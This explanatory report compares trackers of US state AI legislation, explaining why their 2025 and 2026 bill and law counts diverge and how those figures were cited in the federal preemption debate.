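Some websites use Plural's figures without analysing any bills, and change the figures when they repeat them. Plural reported 19 new AI laws from seven states in two weeks. On 13 April, Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) gave the two-week period correctly but called it the biggest burst of AI lawmaking in American history, which Plural had not claimed. Later that month, Intelligibberish wrote that the 19 laws came from eight states over five weeks.

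The five weeks probably run from mid-March, when Plural's total was 6, to the day of the new article. But Plural's count of 25 dated from early April, and the website added no laws from the weeks between then and the article. Using the longer period cuts the apparent pace from more than nine laws a week to fewer than four. The eighth state may be Nebraska, whose governor signed a chatbot law on 14 April, too late for Plural's list.

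Other sources also got the dates wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions' *19 New State AI Laws in Two Weeks* (2026) places the laws in the last two weeks of March, while its *19 State AI Laws in Two Weeks* (2026) places them in April. Neither is quite right, because New York's governor signed S 8828 on 27 March and Tennessee's law on AI therapists followed on 1 April. AI Law Wiki gives 19 as the count for the whole first quarter, which leaves out the six laws that Plural had already counted by mid-March. The March version from Tech Jacks Solutions calculated the total of 25 by adding 6 and 19 and advised readers to verify the sum before citing it, although Plural had given the total in its post.

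## How does Plural compare with other trackers, and why do their counts differ?

Published counts of state AI bills for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208. They differ mainly because the organizations chose to list different bills, and to a lesser extent because they stopped counting on different days. Plural's published counts cover only spring 2026, so it has no 2025 total to compare with the others.

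### Raw data, broad lists and narrow lists

LegiScan is the closest substitute for Open States. It leaves users to decide which bills concern AI. Its free API allows 30,000 queries a month, enough to check 1,000 bills a day at one query each. National API subscriptions cost $6,000 or $12,000 a year, and the more expensive one can refresh a customer's copy of the database every 15 minutes. LegiScan publishes new bulk files every Sunday in its *National Legislative Datasets*, while Open States updates its session files monthly. LegiScan's CC BY 4.0 licence requires users to give credit, but Open States data are in the public domain and require none.

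Two organizations, NCSL and MultiState, keep broad lists of AI bills. NCSL is an association of state legislatures, and MultiState is a company that tracks bills for hundreds of clients. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, its list combines the clients' different ideas of what counts as AI policy. The list therefore covers study committees, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars.

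The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit, keeps a much shorter list. Its report *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. It left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and subjects such as elections, housing and public education. It included bills on government agencies if the requirements would probably affect the agencies' suppliers.

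The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is stricter still. It covers only bills that bind private organizations and apply across industries, so it excludes a law on AI in hospitals.

| Service | What it lists | Updates | Cost | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural and Open States | All bills, plus an AI list with no published inclusion rule | Database at least daily; session files monthly | Bulk data free; unlimited tracking $609 a year | Policy teams, researchers |
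| LegiScan | All bills; users write their own search | Bulk files weekly; paid feeds within hours or minutes | Free for 50 bills; national plans $1,000 or $3,000 a year | Individuals, advocates, developers |
| NCSL | AI bills, broadly understood, including those from some territories | Periodically | Free to read | Legislators and their staff |
| MultiState | AI bills and related technologies, broadly understood | Public totals periodically; client service in real time | Public map free; client service paid | Corporate government affairs teams |
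| Gluck and colleagues at FPF | Bills likely to affect companies | One report on the 2025 sessions | Free | Companies, policymakers |
| IAPP | Cross-industry bills that bind companies | Occasionally | Free to read | Privacy and compliance staff |

Three of these organizations have counted "private-sector" AI bills for 2025, but their totals differ too much for the label alone to be informative. NCSL counted 589, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). FPF counted 210, and IAPP had counted 56 as of July.

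### Six counts of 2025

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reported on 21 November that 136 of 1,136 bills had become law. It gave the share as 10%, but the correct figure is 12%. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, Brookings, 2025) counted 260 bills and 22 laws by 27 June.

The Transparency Coalition (2025) reported 73 laws from nearly 600 bills. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) uses figures from IAPP and from a database that Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab built mainly with LegiScan's API.

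| Count | Date in 2025 | Bills | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, from Winters and Weiland | July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| FPF, from Gluck and colleagues | October | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| Brookings, from Dawson and colleagues | 27 June | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| Vanderbilt, from Winters and Weiland | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| MultiState | 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |

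MultiState's bill total is more than five times FPF's, and nearly all of the difference comes from their rules for which bills to include. The date explains almost none of it, because the counts are only weeks apart and most legislatures have adjourned by that time of year.

MultiState sorted its 136 laws by what they require. Of these, 65 deal with deepfakes, and only 26 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, which is close to FPF's count of 20.

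The two short lists still don't match. FPF discusses Utah SB 226, Connecticut SB 1295 and Montana SB 212 as enacted laws with consequences for companies, but none of them is among MultiState's 26. MultiState includes an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles.

FPF's count of 20 includes nine bills that were still awaiting a governor's decision. Counting only the 11 that governors had signed gives a rate of 5%. The report's pass rates for separate categories of bills are harder to use, because together they imply roughly 30 laws rather than 20.

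The date matters more for Brookings, which stopped counting in June. Brennen reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 159 by the end of the year, so about three quarters came in the first half. If MultiState's laws arrived at the same pace, it would have had about 110 at mid-year, compared with Brookings' 22. MultiState's later date therefore explains perhaps 26 of the 114 laws between the two counts, and the rest must come from Brookings' rule or from laws it missed.

 

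Brookings lists 53 bills on sexual images and 33 on elections, none of them signed into law. MultiState counts 65 deepfake laws, while New York University counted only 38 AI laws of any kind enacted after 1 July. If MultiState and New York University counted the same way, at least 27 of the deepfake laws already existed by that date. Brookings had probably missed some of them or not yet updated their status.

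The FPF and Brookings lists differ more than their totals suggest, because those 86 bills make up a third of Brookings' list and FPF's rule excludes election bills and changes to criminal law.

Vanderbilt's count of 219 laws is the hardest to explain, because MultiState counted three months later and found far fewer laws among a similar number of bills. One possible reason is that a broad search can pick up state budgets that mention AI only once, which legislatures have to pass.

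### Counting 2026

By March 2026, state lawmakers had introduced 1,561 AI bills in 45 states, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). NCSL's tracker listed just over half as many on 20 March, with more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

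Plural's collection held at least 742 bills in early April, and roughly 1,280 by the earlier estimate. The actual number may be closer to either of the other two counts. The collection includes bills from Congress.

Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported "more than 1,500" bills on 15 June, but this adds little because MultiState's count had already exceeded 1,500 in March.

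Plural's *The AI Governance Watch April 2026* (2026) counted 25 laws in early April, and New York University counted 109 on 1 July. The counts don't conflict, since three busy legislative months separate them. Plural also includes a data center category in its AI collection, while New York University counted 28 data center laws separately, which would bring its total to 137 if added.

Whether a tracker counts bills or laws affects how 2026 compares with 2025. By March, MultiState had counted more bills for 2026 than for all of 2025. But New York University counted 109 laws from 29 states, down from 121 laws from 39 states a year earlier. The center publishes a summary every December, which should give a better comparison.

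### Why similar lists still disagree

A bill that carries over from one year to the next can appear in both years' counts. MultiState found that 23 of the 44 states that began the second year of a session in 2026 let unfinished bills continue. In the other 21, a legislator has to refile the proposal, which gets a new number. Adding the 2025 and 2026 totals would therefore count some proposals twice in both groups of states, unless the tracker removes repeats.

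The year a state assigns to a legislative session can also differ from the calendar year. MultiState's list for 2025 includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024, because they belonged to the 2025 session.

Companion bills inflate the number of bills introduced. MultiState counts each pair of New York companion bills as one when counting laws but as two when counting bills, so its 12% pass rate slightly understates the share of proposals that succeed.

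Federal bills are easier to separate from state bills if the tracker labels them. MultiState counted 635 state bills in 2024 and another 107 in Congress, so including the federal bills would raise the total by 17%.

Amendments complicate the count of laws, as New York's S 8828 did in Plural's list. Utah SB 332 is a similar case for MultiState. It is the only 2025 law in MultiState's group of broad duties on businesses that use AI, and it only keeps a 2024 Utah law in force for longer.

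Counts can also differ because "passed" can mean signed into law or only approved by both chambers. In April, Plural had 25 signed laws and another 27 bills that had cleared both chambers, so counting both groups would have more than doubled its total. In November 2025, New York's RAISE Act had cleared both chambers and was awaiting the governor's decision. MultiState left it out at that point, then included it in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which lists 144 laws for the year. MultiState's tracker page lists 145.

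### The political use of "1,000 bills"

In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters often cited the number of bills. In May, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* that legislators had introduced 1,000 bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. The article doesn't name a tracker, and its total includes some federal bills. The venture capital firm a16z wrote in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states had proposed "more than 1,000 AI laws", which can obscure the fact that most would fail.

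The Senate rejected the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains a complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" but no bill total. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the number as "over 1,000 different AI bills" without a source.

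David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, used the figure at the signing. Commersant's *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation* quotes him as adding that over 100 bills had passed. That fits both MultiState's count and NCSL's. PYMNTS reported that an NCSL official had spoken that autumn of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws. Sacks's remarks don't show which count the White House used.

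Sacks also said the bills were moving through legislatures "right now", according to FedScoop. MultiState had counted only seven states still in session three weeks earlier.

Critics also relied on trackers, and usually named them. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) answered Sacks with MultiState's count of 136 laws, 26 of which imposed duties on AI companies. Hayden then used NCSL and MultiState data to examine 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, and found that 33 regulated developers or businesses using AI. By then Sacks was citing 1,200 bills "this year", which matches MultiState's total for 2025. Its figure for 2026 was already higher.

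Steven Adler's *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* examined the bills and found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI, and about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. At those rates, about 60 of 1,000 bills would be AI bills that put specific requirements on developers.

The critics are right that 1,000 bills is a bad measure of regulation, but a short list of binding laws doesn't prove that the burden is light. Frazier and Thierer worried that a few large states could each require a different audit of the same AI model. Three such laws might cost a developer more than a hundred deepfake bans would. Someone would have to compare what the laws require to determine how heavy the burden is.

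Dates can distort the critics' numbers too. Winters and Weiland found that 62% of the 219 laws in Vanderbilt's database came from states Trump had won, but their data stop on 11 August, before California's governor signed a large group of AI bills. On FPF's shorter list, Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of the enacted measures before those signings and nearly 41% afterwards. The 62% would probably have stayed above half, because California would have needed more than 50 new laws to push it lower. Still, that figure shouldn't be used to describe laws that regulate companies.

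### Which tracker for which task

For a compliance check, it is best to start with two narrow lists, since one may omit a relevant law. IAPP and FPF both include Utah SB 226, for example, but MultiState's list of 26 laws does not. Narrow lists can also go out of date. IAPP's October 2025 version listed 1 February 2026 as the Colorado AI Act's effective date, although legislators had already postponed it to June. During a legislative session, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) covers pending bills that affect companies, but it omits insurance. An insurer would do better with Plural's broader list, which includes new insurance laws in Utah and Washington.

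Measuring a trend over several years requires the same counting rule each year. New York University's counts work well for laws, especially when they compare the same date in each year. MultiState's bill totals rose from under 200 in 2023 to 1,208 in 2025, a jump too large to be an artefact of its counting method. Smaller changes in its totals are less certain, because MultiState builds its list around clients' interests and may add bills as those interests widen. A researcher can avoid this problem by running the same search over old and new sessions in Open States or LegiScan.

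Those two are also the best sources for reading full texts in bulk. For a single bill, the legislature's own website is safer because it shows which words the bill would add or delete.

The choice for daily alerts depends mostly on how many states someone follows. LegiScan advertises daily emails with its top tracking plan, which costs $100 a year for one state and $3,000 for the whole country. Plural's unlimited tracking is cheaper for national coverage but more expensive for a single state. A resident following a few proposals may not need to pay, because LegiScan's free account can track 50 bills.
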